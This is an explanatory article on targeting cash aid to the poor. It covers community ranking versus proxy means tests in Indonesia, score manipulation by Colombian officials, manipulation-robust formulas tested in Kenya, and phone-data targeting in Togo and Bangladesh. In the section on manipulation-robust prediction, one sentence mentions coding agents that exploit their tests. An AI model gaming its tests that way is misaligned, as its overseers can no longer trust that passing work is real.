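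Most of the extra mistakes involved families near the poverty line, so they had little effect on the poverty rate. In a simulation that paid each chosen household about $10 a month, the rate fell from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and to 32.0 percent with the meetings. Using a lower poverty line, it fell from 15.6 percent to 14.0 percent with the formula and to 13.7 percent with the meetings. Neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant.

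The fixed number of places per village handicapped the formula, because its scores can be compared across villages, unlike a village's own ranking. Alatas and colleagues calculate that without that restriction, the formula's lead over the meetings would have been about 6 points instead of 3.

### Favouritism and fatigue

The experiment found little sign of the usual objection to letting villages decide, that local leaders will steer the money to their friends. The researchers tested for this by restricting a random half of the meetings to at most seven people, picked by the neighbourhood head. These meetings had nearly the same error rate as the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money at an open meeting than under the formula.

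That is good evidence about a single payment of $3, but weaker evidence about a monthly benefit that lasts for years, which would be much more worth capturing. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the system over time.

Fatigue seems to have been a bigger problem. The first household ranked at a meeting was about 6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although the estimate is imprecise. At the start, the meetings did slightly better than the formula. Households were ranked in the order their shuffled cards came up, so a different idea of poverty could not explain why errors depended on that order. Fatigue may therefore explain a good part of the 3-point gap between the meetings and the formula, and conceivably all of it.

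### What villagers meant by poor

Fatigue can't explain why the meetings' rankings agreed less with consumption but more with other measures of welfare. The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with four other rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the survey before the experiment, people had ranked their neighbours privately and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest.

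| Ranking used for comparison | Formula | Meetings | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded consumption per head | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Families' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The 0.75 partly reflects the same community answering the same question twice, so it is weaker evidence than the last row. Each family knows its own circumstances, and the meetings matched families' views of their own circumstances more closely than the formula did.

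Among families with the same formula score, those who consumed more also tended to rank higher with their neighbours, so the neighbours knew something about consumption that the formula had missed. Their rankings apparently differed from consumption at least partly because they were weighing other things too, not only because they knew too little about it.

At the same consumption per head, people at the meetings ranked a widow's household about 11 percentile points poorer than a typical one, and a family with ties to local leaders 5 points richer. They ranked a family twice as large about 11 points richer, presumably because people who live together share housing and cooking. Doubling a family's consumption per head made it rank about 14 points richer. Ethnic minorities were ranked somewhat poorer than their consumption implied, rather than being marked down as undeserving.

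### When the formula and the neighbours disagree

A 2010 version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), sets out the problem in symbols. In slightly simplified form, the government and the village each try to make a different sum as large as possible:

Government: Σ gᵢ u(cᵢ)

Village: Σ vᵢ w(cᵢ, Xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is household i's consumption, and Xᵢ is its other circumstances, such as widowhood or the number of dependants. The functions u and w turn these into welfare, and gᵢ and vᵢ are the weights that the government and the village put on each household. Both sums are proxies for how well off households really are, and the village's may be more accurate. So a list could score worse against consumption either because it was a poor attempt to find the households that consume least or because it followed a better definition of poverty.

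The best argument for consumption is that it means the same thing everywhere. A national programme has to choose between poor families in different villages, and a ranking made within one village can't help with that. Consumption is also easier to check. When a village's list departs from the survey, an outsider can't easily tell whether the villagers knew better, got tired or did someone a favour. Being easy to check doesn't make a measure right, as defenders of local judgement can reply, but a ministry that gives up its reference measure also gives up its main way of finding mistakes.

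However, neighbours know things that a month's spending does not reveal, such as whether a widow is living on savings or a family has rich relatives to turn to when a harvest fails. The experiment supports this for long-run prospects, but gives much less support to the common claim that neighbours notice recent misfortunes. Neither the private rankings nor the meetings placed families with a recent loss of income noticeably lower, and the meetings made no clear allowance for disability or serious illness.

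The meetings also won more approval than the formula. Villages that used the formula averaged 1.7 complaints in the comment box, compared with 0.6 in villages that held meetings. About 94 percent of neighbourhood heads thought the meetings were an appropriate method, compared with 57 percent for the formula. Approval doesn't reliably show whether a list is correct, and here it may have come partly from knowing that local people had decided, since restricted meetings pleased villagers as much as open ones. But a government whose officials have refused to hand out the money still has reason to care about approval.

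Better measurement can resolve some of this disagreement. If villagers are right that large families live more cheaply per person, statisticians can adjust the consumption measure for family size and refit the formula. Local rankings then serve as a test of the reference measure. But no adjustment will settle whether aid should be based on present hardship or future prospects, because that is a disagreement about the purpose of the aid.

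The hybrid was clearly the worst option because it was no more accurate than the meetings, less popular, and the most expensive. Alatas and colleagues suggest that reversing the order might work better, by applying the formula first and then having villagers add very poor families it had missed.

### Making people apply

Families also know their own situation, and a programme can use some of that knowledge by requiring them to do something to receive help. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports a later Indonesian experiment that compared two ways of enrolling people in a conditional cash programme. In some villages, officials visited households and automatically enrolled those who passed an asset test. In others, people had to apply before officials gave them the same test.

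It isn't obvious in advance that requiring people to apply should improve targeting. An earlier draft, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, points out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost earnings but may be a greater hardship for a poor person.

Requiring people to apply worked well in practice. According to the draft's figures, quoted by the blog Roving Bandit (2012), recipients' consumption was 13 percent lower where people had to apply, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits. The first result makes sense if comfortable families, whom an imperfect formula would sometimes let in by mistake, mostly don't bother to apply. The second is more surprising, since applying can't help a family pass an asset test. The most likely explanation is that automatic screening had never reached many of the poorest households.

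A small hurdle was useful, but making the application slightly harder, for instance by moving the office further away, brought no further improvement. The researchers judged success by consumption, so the experiment shows how to find people who are poor under the government's definition but provides little evidence about whether that definition is right.

### The poorest, or those whom aid helps most

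Villagers and ministries both assumed that the money should go to whoever is worst off. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether giving it to other people might do more good. They used an experiment in rural Kenya in which GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. That was three quarters of what an average household spent in a year.

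A machine-learning method used 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests to predict what each of 4,749 households would consume per head without the grant and how much the grant would raise its total consumption. Nobody can observe that increase for a single household, because no household both gets the grant and goes without it. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average increase for groups of similar households, so this approach needs an experiment, while an ordinary proxy means test needs only a survey.

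The goal of reaching the most deprived households conflicted with the goal of reaching those that would gain most. The half of households predicted to be most deprived consumed 31 percent less per head than the average, while the half predicted to gain most consumed 25 percent more. But the grant raised consumption 64 percent more in the second group than in the first. (Some families were in both groups.) Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger families were better off to begin with and also gained more, perhaps because they can more easily spare an adult for a risky venture.

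The choice again depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer family. For small gains, the value of paying a household is approximately

W′(y) × Δ

where y is its consumption per head without aid, Δ is the increase in its total consumption, and W′(y) is the worth of an extra dollar at that level. Suppose family A consumes $10 per head a week and would gain $2, while family B consumes $15 and would gain $4. If a dollar's worth falls in proportion to consumption, A scores 2/10 = 0.20 and B scores 4/15 = 0.27, so the money should go to the richer family. If it falls with the cube of consumption, as in Hanna and Olken's main calculation, A scores 0.0020 and B 0.0012, and A should get it.

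Across a conventional range of such preferences, the Kenyan calculation chose at least as many households from the half that gained most as from the most deprived half. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

That seems a little strong. Under the proportional rule used for A and B, the group averages put the most deprived half about 10 percent ahead, so the result must depend on how gains and consumption vary among individual households. The result also concerns one large grant, which a family can invest, among people poor enough to live in thatched houses. The pattern might well be different for small monthly payments for food.

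Gains are also much harder to predict than poverty. When Haushofer and colleagues tried ordinary least squares, the households it picked gained far less than predicted. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) likewise found that real datasets can contain too little information to predict who will benefit. In its simulation of a more accurate predictor, targeting by benefit gave better results unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping those at highest risk.

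Someone still has to decide which gains count. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) shows that a programme designed to reduce the poverty rate as far as possible will favour people just below the line, because they are the cheapest to lift over it. The worst-off then get nothing, since even a large payment may leave them poor and the rate unchanged.

### One registry for every programme

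Indonesia has since moved towards a single national answer. In February 2025, a presidential instruction merged three databases into one registry, known by its Indonesian initials as DTSEN, which all social assistance must now draw on (Ministry of Social Affairs, 2025, *President Signs DTSEN Instruction*). The social affairs minister said the reason was that about 45 percent of spending on two of the largest programmes was suspected of missing its target (Antara News).

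The registry sorts families into deciles, or tenths, from poorest to richest. The ministry and local governments update the data every three months, but Antara News reports that only the statistics office may set the deciles and that other agencies may no longer keep their own lists. Local people therefore still supply information but don't decide who counts as poor. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Indonesia's Ombudsman found that some residents of Central Bangka mistakenly thought village or district offices chose their decile.

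Mufarida (2026) reports in *DTSEN Temukan 4,33 Juta Penerima Bansos Baru* that by September 2026 the registry had found 4.33 million recipients whom earlier lists had missed. This is evidence against the old lists, but it doesn't measure how many poor families the new one leaves out. Khalisha (2026) reports in *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* that the statistics office acknowledged the same month a 23 percent error rate in the model that estimates household spending. That rate applies to estimated spending, so it can't be compared directly with the exclusion errors in the experiment.

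Families have complained that the registry makes them look richer than they are. *Getting social assistance targeting right* (Maharda, 2026) argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the system, not abandon it. *‘Desil-desilan’* (Nugroho, 2026) argues that the problem goes deeper, because officials treat an uncertain estimate as fact when they decide, for example, who may buy subsidized fuel.

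Deciles can also mislead because they are relative. Republika's *Ini Penjelasan Kemensos Soal Perubahan Desil DTSEN* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that a family's position can change for this reason, so a household may move up a decile simply because others have become poorer. In CNN Indonesia's *BPS Bersuara soal Tuduhan Manipulasi Desil Demi Turunkan Kemiskinan* (2026), the statistics office denies that it sets deciles to make poverty look lower. Moving families between deciles could not by itself shrink the bottom decile, which by definition holds a tenth of them.

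The government is now building a nationwide digital system for distributing aid and hopes to register about 48 million families in it (Antara News, *RI targets 48 million families for digital social assistance*, 2026). People can object to their data or ask for corrections through official channels (RRI, *Digital Social Protection System Updated to Improve Aid Accuracy*, 2026). This should help a family whose house or job is wrongly recorded more than it helps a widow whose data are correct but whose neighbours would have ranked her as poorer than the formula does.

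## Colombia: what happened once officials knew the formula

Indonesian families can see which questions the government asks but not how much each answer counts. Colombian officials were in much the same position until 1997, when the government showed them the formula for the national poverty score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) uses records of the scores to trace what happened next.

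The score comes from SISBEN, the Spanish acronym for "System of Beneficiary Selection". In its first version (1994 to 2003), municipalities interviewed families at home, and software turned about 24 of the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance and, after 2002, for several other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality scheduled its own interviews and processed the answers, so local politicians who could gain votes from low scores also controlled the data.

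A single answer could determine whether a family qualified. Camacho and Conover list the points for every answer in their article's web appendix. A dirt floor earned 0 points and a cement floor about 3.7, so if the form recorded dirt instead of cement, a family with a score of 50 would drop to about 46.3 and qualify.

### Interviews before elections

At first, politicians used the interviews themselves to win support. In an earlier draft of the article, Camacho and Conover (2010) report that the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most clearly before the 1997 election. Many people believed that an interview was enough to make them eligible, so a mayor could win goodwill just by sending interviewers. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but that goodwill could help their party's candidate or their own later run for another office.

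Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the families may have answered truthfully. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. The bursts of interviews before elections stopped after 1998. By then, a suspicious number of families had scores just low enough to qualify.

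### How the break reveals manipulation

A score of 47 is just a number that planners chose, and nothing about a family's life changes there. Without manipulation, the share of families at each score may rise or fall gradually, but it should not jump at 47.

To check this expectation, Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula's arithmetic did not favour scores just below 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits to gain from their answers, and found no break in the scores at the cutoff.

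To measure the break in the real scores, they plotted the share of each year's interviews at each score. They then fitted separate trends on the two sides of 47, using nearby scores, and extended both trends to the cutoff. The gap between the two trends at 47 is the size of the break. It was between 0.02 and 0.08 in each year from 1994 to 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. In 1998 it jumped to 0.87, and by 2001 it had reached 1.68. (The units appear to be percentage points of the year's interviews.)

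Neither Colombia's 1999 recession nor any improvement in how municipalities found poor neighbourhoods would produce a sharp break at exactly 47, although either could have lowered many scores. The break also appeared almost as soon as officials learned the formula, which makes an innocent explanation very hard to believe.

However, the break does not show who changed the answers. A family could have lied, an interviewer could have helped it lie, or a clerk could have altered the form later. Camacho and Conover therefore recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the official scores, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47, so in most places someone had falsified the answers rather than overwritten the final score. The exceptions included four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

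The method also misses falsification that moves people far below the cutoff. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. These scores would not create a break at 47. Camacho and Conover found them by searching each municipality's records for families with almost identical answers in the same month.

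That search flagged about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom scored below 47, compared with about half in the 1993 survey. Some of the matching answers may be honest, because families who own very little will often answer similarly. But honest interviewing could not produce 45,000 matching interviews in a day, and the staff shared across interviews suggest that officials, rather than families, were responsible.

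Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that tampering changed the scores of three million people between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that the tampering may have done some good if those people were in need. This is reasonable, since such formulas miss many poor families, but a mayor looking for votes has little reason to choose the neediest.

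### Why close races had larger breaks

Camacho and Conover explain the timing and location of the cheating with a model of a mayor who weighs votes against the risk of getting caught. In simplified form, the mayor chooses p, the share of people above the cutoff whose scores he will lower, to make this as large as possible:

G(1 − F)p − cp²/2

Here F is the share of people already below the cutoff, G is the value to the mayor of the votes that lower scores can win, and c is the cost of cheating. The cost rises with the square of p because widespread cheating is easier to notice. The best choice for the mayor is

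p = G(1 − F)/c

Once officials knew the formula, they could cheat more easily, which lowered c and raised p. In a close race each vote is worth more, so G is larger and the mayor cheats more.

To test this, they measured the break in each municipality by taking the share of interviews with scores in the three points below 47, subtracting the share in the three points above, and dividing the difference by three. They used only interviews from the six months before an election. They measured competition as 1 minus the winner's lead as a share of all votes, so a race that ended 55 to 45 scores 0.9. They took this figure from the previous election because cheating could have affected the result of the current one.

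Within the same municipality across elections, a winner's lead 18 percentage points narrower was associated with a break about 0.18 standard deviations larger. By my own conversion of the reported averages, this would be roughly 1.5 percentage points more interviews just below the cutoff, relative to just above it.

This result is much less certain than the break itself because it rests on only 132 observations. As a check, Camacho and Conover repeated the test with interviews from a year before each election and got a smaller estimate of 0.07. Given the margins of error, that estimate is not clearly different from either zero or 0.18. Breaks were also slightly smaller in places with more community organizations or newspaper readers, which fits the idea that scrutiny makes cheating riskier.

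### The redesign

Colombia began a second version of SISBEN in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also limited interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover also recommended heavier penalties and better detection.

Keeping the formula secret did not end manipulation. Secrecy makes it hard for an official to know how many answers to change, but anyone can guess that a dirt floor looks poorer than a cement one. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that found manipulation by individuals under the second version of SISBEN. Third and fourth versions have followed.

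Another defence is to check answers against tax, payroll or property records, as Chile now does, because a municipal clerk who can alter a form usually can't alter another agency's files. The check works only for people and possessions that appear in those records.

### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Families, like officials, might manipulate scores, perhaps even by giving up things that make them look prosperous. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a nationwide Indonesian experiment.

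In 2015 the government sent interviewers to 25 million households to decide who should get aid. In randomly chosen provinces the questionnaire asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the others it asked about the number of rooms. A second pair of questions covered mobile phone SIM cards and modern toilets. The government usually repeats its questions from one round to the next, so a family that wanted future aid had a reason to hide a television or avoid buying one.

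About six months later, a separate national survey asked all households about all four items. The sample was 297,276 households, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments. Where the earlier questionnaire had asked about televisions, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. But retailers' figures showed no fall in sales, and Banerjee and colleagues calculate that false reporting accounted for at least 96 percent of the difference. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported, and the number of active SIM cards did not fall.

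This is good evidence that an ordinary proxy means test does not stop people buying televisions, but weaker evidence about a published formula. Indonesian families did not know how much a television counted, and it actually counted for nothing because the government left the new questions out of the formula. A family that knew it would lose its health insurance if it bought a television might behave differently.

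The false answers are still a problem because they appeared in a survey that Indonesia uses to calculate poverty rates and that had no role in choosing who got aid. If people's caution in eligibility interviews carries over to ordinary surveys, the reference measure also becomes less reliable, and a new formula fitted to that survey will reflect the false answers.

### Jobs that people did not take

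There is more evidence that people really change their behaviour when eligibility depends on work. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, describes her research on Indonesian cash transfers that began in 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the first year after the later programmes, employment fell by about 2 percent relative to its average and formal employment by about 8 percent. Recipients became less likely to take formal jobs, but not significantly more likely to leave them.

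The payments did not shrink as earnings rose, so recipients had no immediate reason to avoid work. Pritadrajati thinks they feared they would lose future aid if they took formal jobs, which are easier for the government to see. In Uruguay, eligibility explicitly depended on registered earnings, and formal employment fell there too. The Indonesian effects were modest and short-lived, and she cites a review of seven randomized evaluations in six countries that found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage work.

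People avoided formal jobs but kept buying televisions, possibly because a television is easy to hide. Employers report formal jobs to the government, so someone who wants to look poor has to turn the job down. If so, stricter checks against official records may lead some people who would have lied to make real changes that leave them worse off. The evidence comes from different programmes and does not test this directly.

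The three kinds of response call for different evidence and different remedies:

| Response | What changes | How to detect it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reporting by families | Answers on the form | Compare answers with sales or other records | Verification |
| Real changes in behaviour | What people buy or where they work | Compare purchases or employment with and without the rule | Less weight on things people should be free to change |
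| Tampering by officials | Answers for many families at once | Look for breaks at the cutoff and duplicate interviews | Independent control of the data |

### A formula that expects manipulation

Most designers either exclude traits that are easy to fake or keep the formula secret and refit it when it stops working. Excluding traits loses information, and Grosh and Baker's simulation of scattered lying in Jamaica suggests that a formula can tolerate some false answers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, instead estimate how much each input will change once it affects a payment, and choose the weights to account for those changes.

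Suppose a formula pays β for each unit of some behaviour, such as a phone call. A person who would naturally make x calls can make more, but the inconvenience grows with the square of the change. If c measures how costly the behaviour is to change, the person gains most by choosing

x* = x + β/c

The change grows with the reward and shrinks as the cost rises. Each extra unit adds β to the payment, so manipulation raises the payment by β²/c in total. Halving the weight on an input cuts this gain to a quarter.

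Manipulation does damage because people differ in how much they manipulate. If everyone manipulated by the same amount, the designer could subtract a constant from every score. But someone who can easily change an input gets a higher score than an otherwise identical person who can't, so the score partly reflects that skill instead of the trait it is meant to predict. An ordinary regression chooses weights that minimize squared error for natural behaviour x. The new method minimizes squared error for the manipulated behaviour x*, which depends on the weights, so it tends to put less weight on inputs that are easy to change.

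Refitting an ordinary regression after people have adapted does not reliably solve the problem. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly this can go, the ordinary formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting it moved the weight to other inputs, people manipulated those instead, and the formula alternated between two bad sets of weights. The manipulation-robust formula had a larger error on the training data, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 after people responded. Coding agents that exploit their tests raise a related problem, although there the training process finds the loopholes, rather than people deciding whether they are worth using.

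### The Kenyan experiment

To test the method on real people, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded each owner's phone use. The app imitated those that Kenyan lenders use to set credit limits from phone data.

1. Participants answered a survey about their income and other traits. This supplied the true values for the formulas to predict.
2. The app recorded several weeks of behaviour without rewarding any of it, to establish what people naturally did.
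3. In other weeks it offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The size of the response showed how costly each behaviour was to change, and how much this varied between people.
4. The researchers fitted an ordinary formula and a manipulation-robust one for each trait, with at most three behaviours in each.
5. Participants then received up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guessed" that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Chance decided which formula applied and whether they could see it.

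Participants who could see the formula got it in plain language. An example in the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent, adds 5 for every 10 calls made, and makes a further deduction for evening texts. Participants also had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

Texting was much easier to change than calling. At half a cent per action, the estimated costs imply that a typical person would send about 14 extra texts a week but make only one extra call. The ordinary formula for income subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the robust one subtracted 0.11 cents and relied mainly on calls.

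The table shows the typical error in payments across all the traits, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 percent. Publishing the robust formula instead led to an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the hidden ordinary formula. When people could see the formula, the robust version's error was 11 percent smaller than the ordinary version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

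The experiment shows that the method can resist manipulation, but not that phone use is a good guide to poverty. A regression on about a dozen phone behaviours explained less than 3 percent of the variation in participants' income. The rewards were also small and the experiment short. People competing for years of benefits would have more reason to find and share easy tricks, which would make the estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate out of date.

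The method also would not have stopped what happened in Colombia. It relies on some inputs being harder to change than others. That is true for a family deciding whether to make more calls or build a worse floor, but a clerk with access to the database can change any answer with the same few keystrokes.

### Secret or published formulas

Secrecy made manipulation harder in Kenya. When participants could not see the formula, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with about 75 percent when they could see it.

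But a secret formula can leak, and people can work it out by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy may also make honest people needlessly cautious. Pritadrajati points out that families who don't know what the formula counts might turn down opportunities for fear of losing aid, although she says little is known about whether this happens.

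The other objection is that people have a right to understand decisions about them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. A ministry can partly meet this objection by showing each family its recorded answers, so that someone with a cement floor can correct a form that lists marble. But the family still can't argue that the formula gives floors too much weight, or find out whether the mistake affected the decision.

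Published weights also help outsiders catch cheating. Because Camacho and Conover had the formula, they could recalculate millions of scores and identify some as impossible. Without it, they could still have found the break at 47 and the duplicate interviews, but could not have shown that most of the tampering was in the answers.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when families supply answers that nobody can check and a small change in an answer can bring a large benefit. It is weaker when the main threat is officials, who are most likely to learn the formula anyway. Under Colombia's first system, officials knew the weights, controlled the data and had a political reason to misuse both. Moving data entry and checking to an agency with nothing to gain from the result would have removed much of the opportunity for manipulation without hiding the formula from families.

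## Togo and Bangladesh: phone records in place of household surveys

The Nairobi app paid small experimental rewards according to how people used their phones. In Togo, the government used phone records to decide who got emergency aid.

When Togo locked down in April 2020, more than half of its 8 million people were living below the international poverty line. The government had no registry of households, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. But it had a voter list from late 2019 that gave each person's home area and occupation. Within weeks it launched a cash programme called Novissi. Informal workers around the capital, Lomé, registered by phone and received about $20 a month as mobile money. The programme paid about 510,000 of them.

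Paying informal workers helped people whose jobs the lockdown had stopped, but it was a bad way to find the poorest. According to Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, the same rule applied nationwide would have found 24 percent of the poorest people, fewer than a lottery. So when the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to rural areas later that year, they worked with these researchers on a new method:

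1. **Choosing areas.** A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries estimated wealth from satellite images, for squares 2.4 km across. The researchers averaged the estimates over each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the programme covered the 100 poorest of 397 cantons.
2. **Choosing people.** Interviewers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020. A second model learned to predict their living standards from about a thousand measures of phone use, such as night-time calls, the number of contacts and the places they called from. The researchers then applied it to every subscriber's records. There was enough money for 29 percent of those who registered.

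The second model learned to predict the score from a proxy means test built on an earlier survey, because a 40-minute phone call was too short to measure consumption itself. The score explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version fitted only to rural households explained just 17 percent of the variation among them. The phone model was therefore predicting a proxy for consumption that was weak in the rural areas where Novissi used the model.

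### What the phone model found

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other methods of selecting the same number of people. The table shows the share of the poorest 29 percent that each method selected.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |
| Poorest cantons first | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 39% | 45% |
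| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 32% | 40% |
| Phone model | 47% | 50% |
| Asset index | 30% | 54% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 63% |

In the rural programme, the phone model identified 47 percent of the poor, compared with 33 percent for choosing whole cantons. But "poor" here means poor according to the proxy means test, so the 47 percent is probably too high. When the researchers used the test score instead of consumption to define poverty in the national data, every method appeared more accurate. The phone model's accuracy relative to the other methods hardly changed, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the 47 percent figure.

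In the national column, which uses recorded consumption, the phone model's lead over choosing cantons shrinks to two points. Paying farm workers did slightly better than either. Much of the phone model's predictive power came from where people lived. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption when it used only the locations of calls, and 0.46 when it used all the phone data. Within 100 cantons that are all poor, location separates people less well and other phone behaviour becomes more useful. This fits a theoretical result by Shirali and colleagues, summarized in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), that predicting for individuals beats choosing whole areas only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high.

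The asset index and the proxy means test were hypothetical options, since both need a household registry and Togo had none. The asset index, which scores possessions without using consumption data, found 54 percent of the poor nationally. The proxy means test found 63 percent, though the researchers call this an upper limit because they built and tested it on the same up-to-date survey. Phone records were therefore a reasonable choice in an emergency, but these results don't justify giving up on household surveys.

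### People who are not in the data

All these figures describe people with phones. The national comparison left out about 2,000 of the 6,171 surveyed households because they gave no phone number or the number showed no recent activity. Households that gave no number were poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Excluding households without active numbers made sense for comparing methods, since Novissi paid through phones and no selection rule could have reached someone without one. But the 50 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all Togo's poor that a phone-based programme would find.

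Let q be the share of poor people who are in the data, and r the share of those people whom the model selects. The programme then reaches q × r of the poor. If 60 of 100 poor people have phones and the model selects half of those 60, the programme reaches 30 percent of the poor, but an audit of phone owners, however large, will show 50 percent because it cannot measure q. A better model raises r but not q, so average accuracy can improve while, as Pritadrajati points out, the programme keeps missing the same households.

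The same gap can hide unfairness. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they could check only households with phone records, and in rural Togo 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men.

Even people with phones could drop out before the model scored them. Only about 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. About 72 percent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts, and the model selected 61 percent of the poor people who registered. Multiplying these rates suggests that Novissi paid fewer than one in five poor voters in those cantons. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different groups and people who tried to register were somewhat poorer than average. Still, more people missed out because they never applied than because the model wrongly excluded them, so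 advertising the program better might have helped more than improving the algorithm.

### The comparison in Bangladesh

A later paper, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), avoided part of this problem by keeping households without phone records in the test. The researchers worked with GiveDirectly in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, on a programme that paid about $300 to each of 22,000 households. They surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households, held ranking meetings in 180 neighbourhoods and, with people's consent, obtained 1,578 measures of phone use from all four phone companies. They trained the models on three quarters of the households and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

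In Bangladesh, about 6 percent of households had no usable phone records, and the study gave them the lowest priority for the money. Households without phones consumed slightly more than the others, so the bias in Togo's data does not occur everywhere and has to be checked in each place.

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Benefit, as a share of perfect free targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 21% | 33% |
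| Community meetings | 26% | 39% |
| Phone model | 32% | 45% |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 59% |

Forty-five survey questions predicted consumption far better than 1,578 measures of phone use. Giving a model both sets of data did not generally improve on the better one alone. A more sophisticated algorithm did not help either. A proxy means test built with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, found 48 percent of the poorest, while one built with ordinary least squares found 51 percent. How well the inputs predict the target matters more than how many there are, and a family's size and possessions apparently predict its consumption better than its phone use does.

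Phone records also seem to predict long-term wealth better than present hardship. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) ran the same analysis in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Correlations between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for wealth indices and from 0.04 to 0.54 for consumption. Aiken and colleagues also report that food security was difficult to predict. These results weaken the hope that phone data, because they arrive every day, will show who has just fallen into hardship.

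### When the cheaper method wins

Phone records can still be the better choice, because surveying every household uses money that could go to families. The last column of the Bangladesh table accounts for the cost of the survey. It starts from a budget of $5 million for 100,000 households and uses the same valuation of extra money as Hanna and Olken's main calculation.

Screening by proxy means test cost $177,900, which left $229 for each chosen household. Screening with phone records cost $46,600, nearly all of it for the consumption survey that both methods needed, and left $236. The extra $7 per household did not make up for the phone method choosing the wrong households much more often.

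In Togo, by contrast, the phone model did slightly better, delivering 68 percent of the benefit of perfect targeting, compared with 66 percent for the proxy means test. A similar budget had to cover 207,000 households, and the phone model was closer in accuracy to the proxy means test than in Bangladesh. The paper puts Togo's survey cost at $4 per household, but its total of $311,650 matches a cost of $1.25. At $4, the phone model's lead would be larger.

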